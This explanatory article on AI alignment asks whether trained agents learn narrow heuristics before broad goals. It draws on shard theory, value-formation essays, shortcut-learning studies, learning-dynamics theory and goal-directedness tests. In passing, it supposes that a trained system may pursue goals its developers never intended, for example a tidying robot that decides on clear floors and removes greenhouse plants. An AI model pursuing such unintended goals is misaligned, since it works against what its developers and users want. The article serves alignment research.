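# Whether AI systems learn narrow heuristics before broad goals

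## Heuristics, goals and the argument from learning order

Researchers in AI safety disagree about the order in which an AI system acquires its dispositions during training. Some expect it to learn many heuristics first and a broad goal much later, if ever. A heuristic is a learned response to features of the present situation that involves no comparison of predicted outcomes. Others expect broad goals to form readily once a system is capable enough, or expect the early heuristics to merge into one goal. The order affects what a system does in situations its training never covered. Heuristics that no longer fit the situation either persist or break down, whereas a system with a goal looks for another way to reach it, even if its developers never intended that goal.

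An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Gradient training adjusts those values in small steps. At each step a program measures how badly the network does on some examples (the loss), calculates which small changes to the values would reduce the loss fastest, and makes those changes. In reinforcement learning the agent receives a reward for what it does, and each step makes the actions that led to reward more likely in similar situations. This strengthening is called reinforcement.

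Each step of this procedure slightly improves the current network, so the procedure does not favour a far better network unless small improvements lead towards it. The agent also does not need to represent its reward. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an essay from the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for alignment researchers, describes reinforcement-learning agents as running whatever computations training has strengthened and, by default, not trying to maximise reward.

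Developers might train a robot to tidy twenty kinds of room, including kitchens, nurseries and offices. After each session, a person scores how tidy the room looks, and the robot receives that score as its reward. At first the robot moves mostly at random. In one nursery session, it happens to knock a red ball into the toy chest. The score rises slightly, and the next update makes that movement more likely when something red is on a nursery floor. After many sessions, the robot tidies all twenty kinds of room well.

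Two different policies would produce that record. The robot might have twenty sets of responses, each specific to a kind of room, such as putting red things into the chest in nurseries, cups into the sink in kitchens, and loose paper into the tray in offices. Or it might predict how each possible action would change the room and choose whichever makes it tidier. Observers may never be able to distinguish these policies by watching the robot in familiar rooms, so somebody has to test it in an unfamiliar situation, such as a nursery with the toy chest nailed shut or a greenhouse.

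### Scope and outcome-direction

The contrast between these policies involves two separate distinctions, one between narrow and broad and the other between habit and goal. The first concerns scope, the range of situations in which a disposition is active. The second concerns whether behaviour is outcome-directed, meaning that the agent chooses it for the outcome the agent expects, and so changes it when that outcome, or the route to it, changes. Together, the two distinctions give four combinations.

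| | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | A narrow reflex: in nurseries, the robot drops anything red into the toy chest | A reflex active everywhere: a language model answers at length, whatever the question |
| Outcome-directed | A narrow goal: in kitchens only, the robot works towards a clear worktop, and finds another place for the cups when the sink is full | A broad objective: in any room, including a greenhouse, the robot works towards tidiness and changes its method when the old one fails |

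A behavior can be broad without being directed at a goal. A model with a habit of answering at length adds three paragraphs to its answer whether the question is about a capital city or inheritance tax, and it need not predict whether the extra text will help anybody. Because the habit appears in every conversation, it can be mistaken for a goal. A chess program, by contrast, compares the positions that its moves would lead to, but its goal is limited to the game.

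Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, also keep the two properties apart. They say a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent from 2018 that generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts with one learned model where each would lead, and scores the predicted results with another. A policy that consists of a single network has no such separable parts, and Ngo and colleagues considered it an important open question how far such policies plan implicitly. Their separate definition of broad scope is wider than the table's, covering long timeframes and large scales as well as wide ranges of tasks and unprecedented situations. A robot that pursued tidiness in every room but never planned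 more than a minute ahead would be broad in the range of situations it covered and narrow in its timeframe.

So there are also two questions about learning order. One is whether dispositions start narrow and widen, and the other is whether they start as reflexes and become outcome-directed. Either change can happen without the other. If the robot's habit of boxing red things spreads from nurseries to all twenty kinds of room, the habit is broader, but the robot still isn't comparing outcomes.

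### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting heuristics first runs as follows.

1. Gradient training acquires first whatever lowers the loss, or raises reward, at least cost from the network's present state. This is cheapest-first learning, a relative of what some call the low-hanging-fruit prior.
2. Situation-bound heuristics cost less to acquire than a broad objective does.
3. What a network learns early stays in it and goes on shaping its behaviour.
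4. Therefore agents hold many heuristics long before they have any single broad goal.

If a system learns the easiest things first, and heuristics are easier to learn than broad goals, it follows only that heuristics come first. It doesn't follow that there will be many of them or that broad goals will take long to appear. The robot will accumulate many heuristics only if the twenty rooms call for different responses and it retains what it learned in nurseries while it learns kitchens. A long delay needs a separate explanation. Perhaps a broad objective is much harder to learn, or perhaps the early heuristics already earn so much of the available reward that little pressure remains to learn anything else.

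The claim that networks learn the easiest dispositions first is empty if "easiest" just means "learned first". To test it, researchers need a measure of difficulty they can apply before training begins, such as how easily a network can extract a given feature from its input. They can then examine checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, to see whether dispositions appear in the predicted order.

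Whether heuristics take less training to learn than broad goals may depend on where training starts. A robot whose network begins with random values has no concept of tidiness. If its makers start from a network that has already learned from a large body of text and images, the network may already contain the concept, and training then only has to connect it to the robot's choice of actions. A disposition useful in all twenty rooms may also be easy to learn despite its breadth, because it receives learning signal from every room. Evidence on this comes from training networks with different starting points on the same rewards, and recording how much training each needs before a heuristic appears and before an objective does.

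To test whether early learning persists, researchers have to track particular heuristics through training. Once the robot can predict what its actions do to a room, its habit with red things might vanish. The habit might also fall dormant and return when prediction is hard, which would be a weaker kind of persistence. To test the separate claim that old habits obstruct new goals, researchers need to compare a network that trains for a long time in a setting where a heuristic suffices with one that skips this period, and see which learns the objective sooner.

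Establishing the order of learning requires testing the robot at many checkpoints in situations that differ from training (out-of-distribution tests). The nailed-down toy chest is such a test, since the two explanations of the robot's skill predict different actions there. A single test of the fully trained robot would not show whether it learned heuristics before goals.

### Shard theory

The expectation of many early heuristics is central to shard theory, a research programme that Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum. Much of the theory is about people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, an October 2022 notice from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, describes human values as influences on decisions, called shards, that past reinforcement has formed and particular contexts activate.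 For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds and strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. The person now has a "friendship-shard", which makes them more inclined to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

*Shard Theory: An Overview* (Udell, 2022) works through a simpler case. A newborn has hardwired reinforcement circuitry and a cortex whose computations start out random. Eventually the baby gets a lollipop onto its tongue, and the sugar triggers the circuitry. The circuitry is too primitive to identify which computation led to the reward, so it strengthens a whole batch. Udell guesses that the batch includes every computation that ran in the last thirty seconds and was not already running just before. One of these computations responds to a bright red disk in the middle of the visual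 field by reaching for it. The next time a red lollipop is in view, that computation runs again, gets another lollipop onto the tongue, and is strengthened further. Random twitches during the first success are also reinforced a little, but they do not reliably bring reward and survive, at most, as tics.

The reaching circuit is a narrow reflex in the sense of the table. Udell describes a simple shard of this sort as a trigger and a rote sequence of movements, not a planner. Shards can also combine. If crying happens to bring a red disk close enough to trigger the reaching, reinforcement strengthens the crying as well, and the combined shard responds to more situations than either part did. Real environments present shifting mixtures of tasks, so each success strengthens many computations. In time, every proxy for reward that the learner can represent, and that brings in a little extra reward,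 gains some influence over behaviour. Udell therefore predicts that unsophisticated reinforcement-learning agents will learn a great many such proxies. Some shards later grow into capable planners, which bargain with one another and work around the simpler ones. Udell finds this hopeful for alignment, because if an agent ends up with many values, developers may manage to instil some good ones, and partial success would be worth having.

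*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a mechanism for the same growth in artificial agents. In many reinforcement-learning set-ups, a second learned function, the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead, and training strengthens any action that leads to a state with a higher estimate. Actions that bring reward immediately are strengthened first, then actions that lead to states where those first actions work, and so on backwards. The tidying robot would learn to let go of the ball above the chest, then to carry a ball it already holds towards the chest, then to walk up to a ball on the floor. At each point it only has to do what makes sense locally. According to the essay, it is much harder to explain how the same updates would come to improve a search over plans instead of adding another heuristic.

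None of this is experimental evidence. The lollipop is an illustration, and it is persuasive partly because the baby's brain assigns credit crudely. A basic reinforcement-learning update is also crude in that it strengthens every action in a successful session, including the useless ones, but it calculates exactly how much each value within the network contributed to each action. How many proxies an artificial agent collects may depend on whether the crude part or the exact part matters more. Udell concedes that the attempt at a theory will probably not succeed, and has no tidy account of why adults get better at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* accepts that training produces shards in agents trained by plain reinforcement learning, but finds the definition so broad that it is difficult to derive predictions that are both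 non-obvious and falsifiable.

### Why others expect a broad goal

Ngo and colleagues do not dispute that early policies are full of heuristics, but they argue that training will push increasingly capable systems towards internally represented goals. Planning uses limited data efficiently and matters most where actions have distant consequences, so they expect developers to build networks that can support it. They expect the goals to be broad because capable policies will learn robust high-level concepts and represent their goals in those terms. A goal with fewer restrictions may also be simpler to represent. "Follow instructions", for instance, is shorter than "follow instructions in English". They cite InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback on English instructions and then followed French ones too.

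The French result is good evidence of wide scope but weaker evidence of outcome-direction, because a reflex to comply with anything that looks like an instruction would carry over to French just as well. InstructGPT had also learned from a large body of text before it was trained to follow instructions, so it may already have had a concept of an instruction, and the result cannot show what a network with no prior training would learn first. The argument is about the direction in which training changes a policy, so a policy could be a collection of habits for most of its training and still end up as Ngo and colleagues expect.

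Ruthenis (2022), in *Value Formation*, also argues that heuristics come first, and that the broad goal is then built out of them. The essay's toy model begins with an agent whose heuristics already obtain, say, half of the possible reward, in an environment too complex for fixed responses to suffice. Training then adds a general-purpose search, a procedure that takes a model of the world and a target and returns actions that should reach it. Ruthenis thinks training cannot make the rewarded objective the search's target, because this would take many changes during which the search contributed nothing, and greedy training makes only changes that help immediately. Removing the heuristics would also discard everything they implicitly encode about the environment. Instead, the heuristics come to supply the search's targets. When the toy chest is full, for example, the robot's nursery habit supplies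 the target of getting the red things out of sight, and the search finds another box.

In the next stage, the agent uses its search to infer what each heuristic tends to bring about, find a single outcome that several of them jointly control, and pursue that outcome directly. Ruthenis describes a man who grew up fond of expensive cars and silk pillows, concludes that he values high status, and from then on would readily trade the cars for yachts. Repeated merging leads towards one global goal, or at least far fewer goals. Most of this happens in the agent's own reasoning, with gradient steps playing little part, and the result depends on which heuristics merge first. The result also need not match what the developers rewarded. For example, a robot that has merged its twenty sets of habits might adopt clear floors as its goal and carry the plants out of the greenhouse.

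This complicates the claim that early learning stays, because the heuristics survive as raw material but no longer control behaviour. A critic who replied beneath the essay saw no reason for that loss of control, and thought generalised shards would more likely go on directing the search. Ruthenis also hesitates over whether a habit such as folding a blanket is the seed of a value or merely a skill, and settles on both, with very little weight as a value. If most early heuristics are skills, even thousands of them would give little indication of what an agent will come to pursue. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* raises the possibility that an agent which plans competently towards a few outcomes would unlearn its old heuristics altogether, as irrelevant or even harmful to earning reward.

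Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes a related process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo expects values early in training to stay close to whatever strategies earned reward. Simplicity then favours merging them, while what Ngo calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values, works against this. Gradient training is one source of conservatism because it changes a network only a little at a time. In Ruthenis's model, an agent can also break a merged value back into the goals it came from, and try to merge those again, if the value conflicts with another or turns out to concern something that does not exist. Ngo describes how further training could narrow an agent's values. An agent that has learned to acquire resources in general, and then trains only where money is the sole resource, may keep the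 narrower goal of acquiring money and lose the broad one. The same could happen to the tidying robot if its makers spent the last months of training in kitchens. If the finished robot's disposition were then limited to kitchens, that would not prove it started out narrow. Only checkpoints from before those months could show whether it did.

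## What makes something cheap to learn

Researchers can estimate how easily a network can learn a disposition in several ways before training begins. These methods can rank the same two dispositions in opposite orders.

Suppose the tidying robot has to judge when a room is finished. In its training rooms, the number of objects on the floor gives the right answer 90% of the time. Brightness gives the right answer 85% of the time, because somebody usually opens the curtains after tidying. But brightness changes every pixel of the camera image, so a network can detect it with almost no processing. Either rule can be stated in a short English sentence, but a program that counts objects in an image is much longer than one that measures brightness, so which rule counts as easier to learn depends on how difficulty is measured.

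| Sense of "cheap" | What makes the cost low | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong learning signal | The feature and the target vary together strongly across the training data | The strength of that relationship, written *s* below |
| High availability | The network can easily extract and use the feature, apart from how predictive it is | Amplifying or burying the feature in artificial data, or calculating how readily the network responds to it |
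| Few parameters that must be right together | The loss falls once a small group of values is right | Counting them in toy models, or estimating how precisely the weights must be set |
| Short description | A short program would compute the same function | Stand-ins such as how far the function's outputs compress |
| Small weights | The network can fit the examples without large weights | The size of the weights needed for a given gap between the classes |
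| Easy to stumble on (reinforcement learning) | The present policy often produces the behaviour by chance | The share of sampled episodes that contain it |

### Signal strength and timing

The clearest result about timing comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studies a linear network simple enough to solve exactly. The network multiplies its input by one layer of weights and then by a second. The paper splits the training data into separate features, each pairing an input pattern with an output pattern. A feature's strength, *s*, measures how strongly its two patterns vary together.

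For a single feature, let *a* be the weight in the first layer and *b* the weight in the second. The network's response to the feature is the product *u* = *ab*, and the network has fully learned the feature when *u* equals *s*. The error is proportional to (*s* − *ab*)², and gradient descent reduces it by changing the weights at these rates:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so when both are close to zero they grow slowly, however large the error is. If the two weights start out equal, the product follows

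du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While *u* is tiny, *s* − *u* is practically equal to *s*, and *u* grows exponentially at a rate of 2*s*. Growth levels off as *u* approaches *s*. Starting from a small value u₀, the response reaches half its final size at time

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s).

The logarithm changes little with *s*, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*.

If two features of strength 4 and strength 1 both start at one millionth, the stronger one reaches half its final size at time 1.90 and the weaker one at time 6.91. The ratio of these times is 3.6 instead of 4 because the stronger feature has further to grow. At time 1.90, the weaker feature has reached only 0.0045% of its final size. A test of the network at that point would find no sign of it, although it has been growing since the start.

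This ordering comes from having two layers. In a one-layer network whose inputs vary equally in every direction, the response follows du/dt = s − u, and every feature reaches half its final size at time 0.69, whatever its strength. If the inputs vary more in some directions, a one-layer network also learns features at different speeds. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) checked the timing numerically by changing the weight of the smallest feature in the data. In both shallow and deep linear models, learning time was close to inversely proportional to that feature's theoretical rate.

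Features take longer to learn in deeper networks. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) gives the equation for deeper linear networks, which is du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u) for three layers of weights. From a starting value of one millionth, a feature of strength 1 takes about 100 units of time to reach half its final size, compared with 7 for two layers. Random initial weights also take time to line up with the features in the data, and this takes longer in deeper networks.

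The exact solution relies on small initial weights, inputs that vary equally in every direction, and features that do not interact. It therefore leaves out gradient starvation, in which one feature weakens the learning signal for another. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a nonlinear network trained on the same task, but warned that the match probably depends on the problem.

The 1/*s* result gives narrow dispositions no inherent advantage, since a feature that matters in all twenty kinds of room can build up a larger *s* than a cue found only in nurseries. It does favour features that a network can learn by gradually strengthening one response. A procedure for predicting outcomes and choosing between them may not be learnable in this way.

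### When availability outweighs predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks prefer an easy cue to a more reliable one. They built artificial data in which they could set a cue's predictivity and availability separately. Each example belonged to one of two classes and contained two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature and a core feature. Each number tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and its predictivity was the probability that its sign indicated the right class. They fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and kept the shortcut's between 0.5 and 0.9.

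Each input was the sum of two vectors, made by multiplying each hidden number by an amplification factor and placing it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Amplifying a feature made it more available without making it more informative. In other experiments, a feature passed through layers of random nonlinear operations, which made it harder to recover.

They trained networks on 3,200 examples and then tested them on a grid of 900 combinations of the two hidden numbers, including many in which the signs disagreed. A network's reliance on the shortcut was the agreement between its decisions and the sign of the shortcut feature, minus the agreement between its decisions and the sign of the core feature. They scaled this so that a network using only the shortcut would score 1 and a network using only the core feature would score −1. Even the best possible classifier may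 make some use of a correlated shortcut, so they subtracted its score:

shortcut bias = network's reliance − best classifier's reliance.

When the shortcut and the core feature both had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive, and in one illustrated case their bias toward it was 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias in tests where the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature and had a predictivity of 0.85. Linear networks had relatively little bias.

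Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. The network relied too much on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable cue. In a data set of birds against land or water backgrounds, networks relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved their accuracy on birds outside their usual surroundings.

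Their mathematical analysis gives a rule for which feature has more influence in very wide two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ, where μ is the distance of the class average from zero in standard deviations. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 to a μ of 1.04. The robot's brightness cue would therefore overtake the object count once it was about 1.24 times as strong in the input. The rule gives only the direction of the bias, not its size, and its derivation relies on several approximations, including little variation within each class.

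Predictivity and availability both affect the learning signal, but Saxe and colleagues' analysis leaves out the effect of availability because it assumes that the data has been rescaled to vary equally in every direction. This rescaling removes any advantage that a feature gets from amplification. Without it, amplifying a feature increases its covariance with the target, and the network learns the feature sooner.

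Hermann and colleagues tested networks after training, so their experiments show which cue a network ended up using, not which it learned first. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked both kinds of cue during training. Their networks had to separate handwritten digits below five from the rest, and the digits' colour served as a shortcut. The networks picked up colour quickly at first, and the digits' shape became dominant only later.

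The training procedure also affects which cue has the advantage. Li and colleagues found that using a smaller batch of examples for each update reduced the bias towards colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it. They explain this with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which each training example strengthens either a shortcut subnetwork or a core subnetwork. In the model, updates calculated from the whole data set favour the shortcut subnetwork, while the randomness of small batches favours the core one. The model starts with the two subnetworks already formed, so it does not explain how training produces them.

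### Measuring availability before training

Hermann and colleagues could set availability because they made their own data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, proposed using the neural tangent kernel to measure it in realistic data. The kernel measures, for every pair of examples, how much a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so it determines in advance how the network will learn.

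The kernel splits the training labels into patterns across the examples, each with an eigenvalue λ. If training minimises squared error, the fraction of a pattern's error that remains after time *t* is e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, so the network learns a pattern ten times as fast if its λ is ten times as large. Lim and colleagues define a cue's availability as its alignment with the patterns that have large values of λ. To find the availability of "water in the background", for example, they label each image by whether it contains water and calculate how well those labels line up with the patterns the network learns fastest. The calculation does not depend on what the network ends up learning, so it does not define the easiest cue to learn as whichever one the network learned first.

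On photographs of birds and celebrities, the researchers found that shortcut labels had higher availability than the correct labels. But they had identified these shortcut labels by inspecting a trained network's predictions, so the measure did not discover an unknown shortcut. In a cleaner test, they added a small patch to images of digits. The patch's availability increased as they enlarged it from one pixel to a seven-by-seven square.

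Lim and colleagues also worked out how a linear network learns when the examples fall into clusters. A cluster with more examples has a larger λ, so the network learns it faster, and it can also have more influence on the finished network. For example, two clusters might lie in perpendicular directions, each a distance of 1 from the origin, with 80% of the examples in one and 20% in the other. If the variance within the clusters is 0.1, their formula gives the corresponding features final weights of 0.89 and 0.67. If the variance is 0.001, both weights are almost exactly 1, so the larger cluster's advantage almost disappears by the end of training.

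How fast a network learns a feature therefore doesn't determine how much influence the feature ends up with. For example, moving a cluster further from the origin speeds up learning but can reduce the final weight of its feature. Lim and colleagues also report that their measure may miss a shortcut when a stronger one hides it. Their theory of learning speed assumes an infinitely wide network, and their exact results are for linear networks. The theory has a more basic limit for the question of heuristics and goals, because a constant kernel can only describe how fast a network learns to use features it already responds to. It therefore can't describe a network that develops a new way of predicting how its actions will change a room.

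The kernel account is also relevant to the idea that networks tend to learn cues that need only small weights. Amplifying a feature lets a network separate the classes by a wide margin, the gap between its outputs and the decision threshold, without increasing its weights. Some researchers regard a bias towards wide margins as the main cause of shortcut learning. It cannot be the only cause, because Lim and colleagues showed that a linear network can still be biased towards the shortcut when a penalty on large outputs controls the margin.

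*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues that set the simplicity of the rule against the size of the margin. One feature separated the classes with a single cut-off, while the other arranged them in three bands and so needed more than one. Networks relied on the feature with the single cut-off even when the other gave a larger margin and so required smaller weights.

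### Parameters that must be right together

A network can improve its response to brightness in small steps that each help, while other abilities may be useless until several parts work together. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, an essay from the summer 2023 SERI MATS research programme, argues that gradient training therefore favours solutions it can build from separately useful pieces.

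The essay compares two ways of reaching the same loss. One uses two circuits, parts of the network that each perform an identifiable computation. Each circuit needs 10 parameters to be right and lowers the loss on its own. The other uses a single circuit that needs 20 parameters to be right at once. If every parameter had only two possible values and training guessed blindly, finding both small circuits would take up to 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 guesses. Finding the large circuit would take up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, which is 512 times as many.

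Greedy search may not find the simplest solution first. A single circuit with 15 parameters is smaller than two circuits with 10 parameters each, but finding it would take up to 32,768 guesses, 16 times as many as finding the pair.

These ratios exaggerate the difference because they assume blind guessing, whereas in real training the gradient indicates how to adjust every parameter, sometimes long before a circuit works. The advantage also disappears if the first small circuit is useless without the second. The essay acknowledges that a circuit's difficulty depends on the shape of the loss around it as well as on how many parameters it needs.

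Ruthenis's claim that training cannot point a new search directly at the rewarded objective is an argument of this kind, because it assumes that the intermediate changes would contribute nothing. It is less clear that this is true of planning in general. A model of how objects move could help the robot grasp things before the robot used it to compare plans. If each part of a planner is useful by itself, greedy training could build the planner in steps.

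The essay also reports an experiment on whether a network learns two solutions when one would be enough. The experimenters combined images of handwritten digits with a second set of patterns, so that the digit and the pattern always indicated the same label from 0 to 9. They made the two tasks roughly equal in difficulty, which they judged by how many independent directions in weight space mattered to each. The network learned both at similar rates instead of stopping once it could recognise one.

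A second solution can be worth learning even when the first works on most images. Suppose the digit circuit assigns probability 1 to the correct label for 90% of images and spreads its probability evenly over the ten labels for the rest. Its average loss is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. If the pattern circuit does equally well and its failures are independent of the digit circuit's, both fail on only 1% of images, and the combined loss is 0.023. The second circuit would add nothing if it failed on the same images as the first. When the failures differ, the network can still reduce its loss after learning one cue, which supports the expectation that agents accumulate many heuristics.

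Measurements of the trained network fitted this explanation. Moving its weights to disable one circuit while preserving the other increased the whole network's loss, but by far less than it increased the disabled circuit's loss. Weights that used only one circuit lay in a valley that sloped down towards weights that used both, so training could keep lowering the loss after finding the first circuit.

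Another experiment in the essay was less favourable to its argument. The experimenters watched circuits form in networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Pairs or triples of circuits often formed at once or very close together. If training simply found one circuit after another, the experimenters would have expected circuits to appear separately and at random intervals. They did not analyse the timing statistically, but the result suggests that greedy search is at best an incomplete description of how circuits form.

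### Theories of learning in stages

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact account of greedy learning for two-layer networks with very small initial weights. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. A dormant neuron's utility measures how closely its output matches the error that the active neurons leave. Training turns the neuron in a direction that increases its utility, and then the neuron grows. The first neuron to accumulate enough utility becomes active, and the loss drops sharply while all the active neurons adjust. This changes the remaining error, so the neurons that are still dormant have new utilities, and the process repeats.

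In this account, how easily a network learns a feature changes during training. A feature may be easy to learn at the start but nearly useless once another feature has removed the same error. Chance also matters, since a neuron that happens to start with larger or better-aligned weights becomes active sooner.

For modular addition, the theory predicts that a network learns wave-like components from largest to smallest. Components of nearly equal size might then appear almost together, which could explain some of the pairs and triples, although Kunin and colleagues studied a different kind of network. They proved that their procedure matches gradient training in one especially simple class of linear networks, but there is no general proof yet. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists other formal results for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks with particular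 training data. It calls learning in stages throughout the training of deeper networks an open problem.

Singular learning theory describes which solutions an idealised learner would favour as it sees more data. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the theory to model training as a series of jumps between qualitatively different solutions. It predicts that a training example's influence changes during training and peaks at these jumps.

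Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended this theory to reinforcement learning. They measure a policy's complexity by its local learning coefficient, λ (unrelated to the λ of the kernel). The coefficient is low if many nearby settings of the weights perform almost as well, and high if good performance requires a more exact setting. Researchers estimate it by sampling weights close to the trained ones and seeing how much worse they do. A policy's regret, *G*, is the difference between the best possible expected reward and its own. After *n* episodes, the idealised learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

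nG + λ log n.

The first term grows faster than the second, so performance eventually outweighs simplicity. The idealised learner keeps a heuristic longer the closer it comes to earning the full reward. If a heuristic's regret is 0.1 higher than a more complex policy's and its λ is 20 lower, the learner favours the heuristic for about the first 1,460 episodes. If its regret is only 0.05 higher, the learner favours it for about 3,230.

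Elliott and colleagues looked for these stages in an agent that searches for cheese on an empty 11-by-11 grid. In the run they illustrate, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random position in the rest. At first, the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later, it moved consistently towards the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally, it went directly to the cheese wherever it was. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose.

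This is direct evidence that a reinforcement-learning agent can learn a crude response before a better one. It does not show a reflex turning into a goal, because a learned response to the cheese's position could produce the same movements as planning on a grid without obstacles. The theory also describes an idealised learner, and its exact relationship to gradient training is unknown.

In reinforcement learning, how easily an agent learns a disposition also depends on whether it ever tries the behaviour. The basic method that Elliott and colleagues used updates the agent only from sampled episodes, so an episode that never occurs has no effect on training, however much reward it would have brought.

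Suppose the robot chooses at random from four actions at every step. It will complete a particular sequence of three actions about once in 64 attempts, but a particular sequence of ten only about once in 1,048,576. Over 10,000 attempts, it would complete the short sequence about 156 times and have less than a 1% chance of completing the long one even once. The long sequence might be easy to describe, such as "repeat the same action ten times", and still be almost impossible to find by chance. A robot that had already learned from recordings of people tidying could produce some long sequences often, so it might learn the same behaviour easily.

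### Greedy search and simplicity

A simplicity prior ranks complete solutions by how simple they are, regardless of the steps that lead to them. The usual measure of simplicity is description length, the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. This length depends on the programming language, and no general method can calculate it, so researchers use substitutes such as Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a sequence repeats itself enough to compress well.

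There is evidence that networks favour simple functions. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who estimated which functions would come up most often if someone chose a network's weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data perfectly. Their estimates agreed well with how often gradient training found each function. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* reports that the more probable functions also tended to have lower Lempel–Ziv complexity. Random sampling has no order of learning, so these results concern the end of training and give little information about what a network learns on the way.

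The experiment with digits and patterns is not a clear test of a simplicity prior. A network that recognises only one of them would have less to learn, but using both can give a lower loss, so a learner that balances simplicity against accuracy might also choose both. A clearer test would need two solutions with equal loss, where the simpler one is harder to build in steps.

Greedy search and a preference for simplicity may also act at different points in training. In every run, Elliott and colleagues saw the estimate of λ fall gradually during the agent's final stage, while the agent's behaviour hardly changed. The agent had apparently learned a policy first and then moved towards a simpler representation of it.

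*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that a science of AI must study how networks change during training, cites evidence that networks learn simple statistics first. Image classifiers first learn differences between the average images of each class, then how features vary together, and only later more complicated relationships. Early in training, language models develop a small subnetwork that predicts the next word from the current one. *Position* also raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent. If so, a heuristic has no advantage merely because it is simple or narrow, and a rule that helps in every situation might be learned first.

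Even if networks favor simple explanations of the world, they may not favor simple goals. Favoring simple explanations improves predictions because many real patterns are simple. If several points lie along a straight line, the line predicts the next one better than an elaborate curve through the same points. Goals do not predict anything, so this reason does not apply to them. A robot whose goal is clear floors and a robot whose goal is tidy rooms may agree about every fact, and the simpler goal is no more likely to be correct, because there is no true goal for it to match.

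A network might still acquire simple goals for other reasons. A compact goal could leave more parameters free for other uses, or the network's structure could favour simple functions of every kind, including those that select its actions. But a simpler goal would probably save little in a robot that already understands its surroundings. The robot needs a concept of tidiness to predict the scores that people give, whether or not tidiness is its goal, and picking the goal from a million concepts takes no more than twenty yes-or-no choices. This weakens Ngo and colleagues' suggestion that goals with fewer restrictions will form because they are simpler. It also means that once a network has the concept, a broad objective may take hardly any more information to represent than a narrow one.

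## How to tell a heuristic from a goal at a given point in training

Nailing the toy chest shut is one way to test whether a heuristic or a goal is producing a checkpoint's behaviour. Researchers need several such tests because the same action can come from habit, a goal or both, as *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes about people.

Researchers can copy a checkpoint exactly, which they can't do with an animal. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend comparing an altered machine with a copy that started out identical but did not go through the same history. Because agents choose their actions partly at random, researchers have to compare many runs of each.

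### Separating the cue from the outcome

In the nurseries where the robot tidies, red things on the floor are usually out of place, so a robot that responds to red acts the same way as one that prefers tidiness. An out-of-distribution test separates the cue from the outcome, for example by including red things that are already where they belong or out-of-place things that aren't red.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model saw a grid written out as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key. In another, the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model picked up the key in every run with the door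 and in 17% of runs without the door.

So whether the model collected the key depended mostly on whether the key was useful, but it still had some tendency to go for a useless one. On the grid without a door, about 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the wrong ones went towards the key. There were few wrong moves, though, and some random mistakes would go that way too. A cleaner test offered two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference would do so in about half. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys mean progress.

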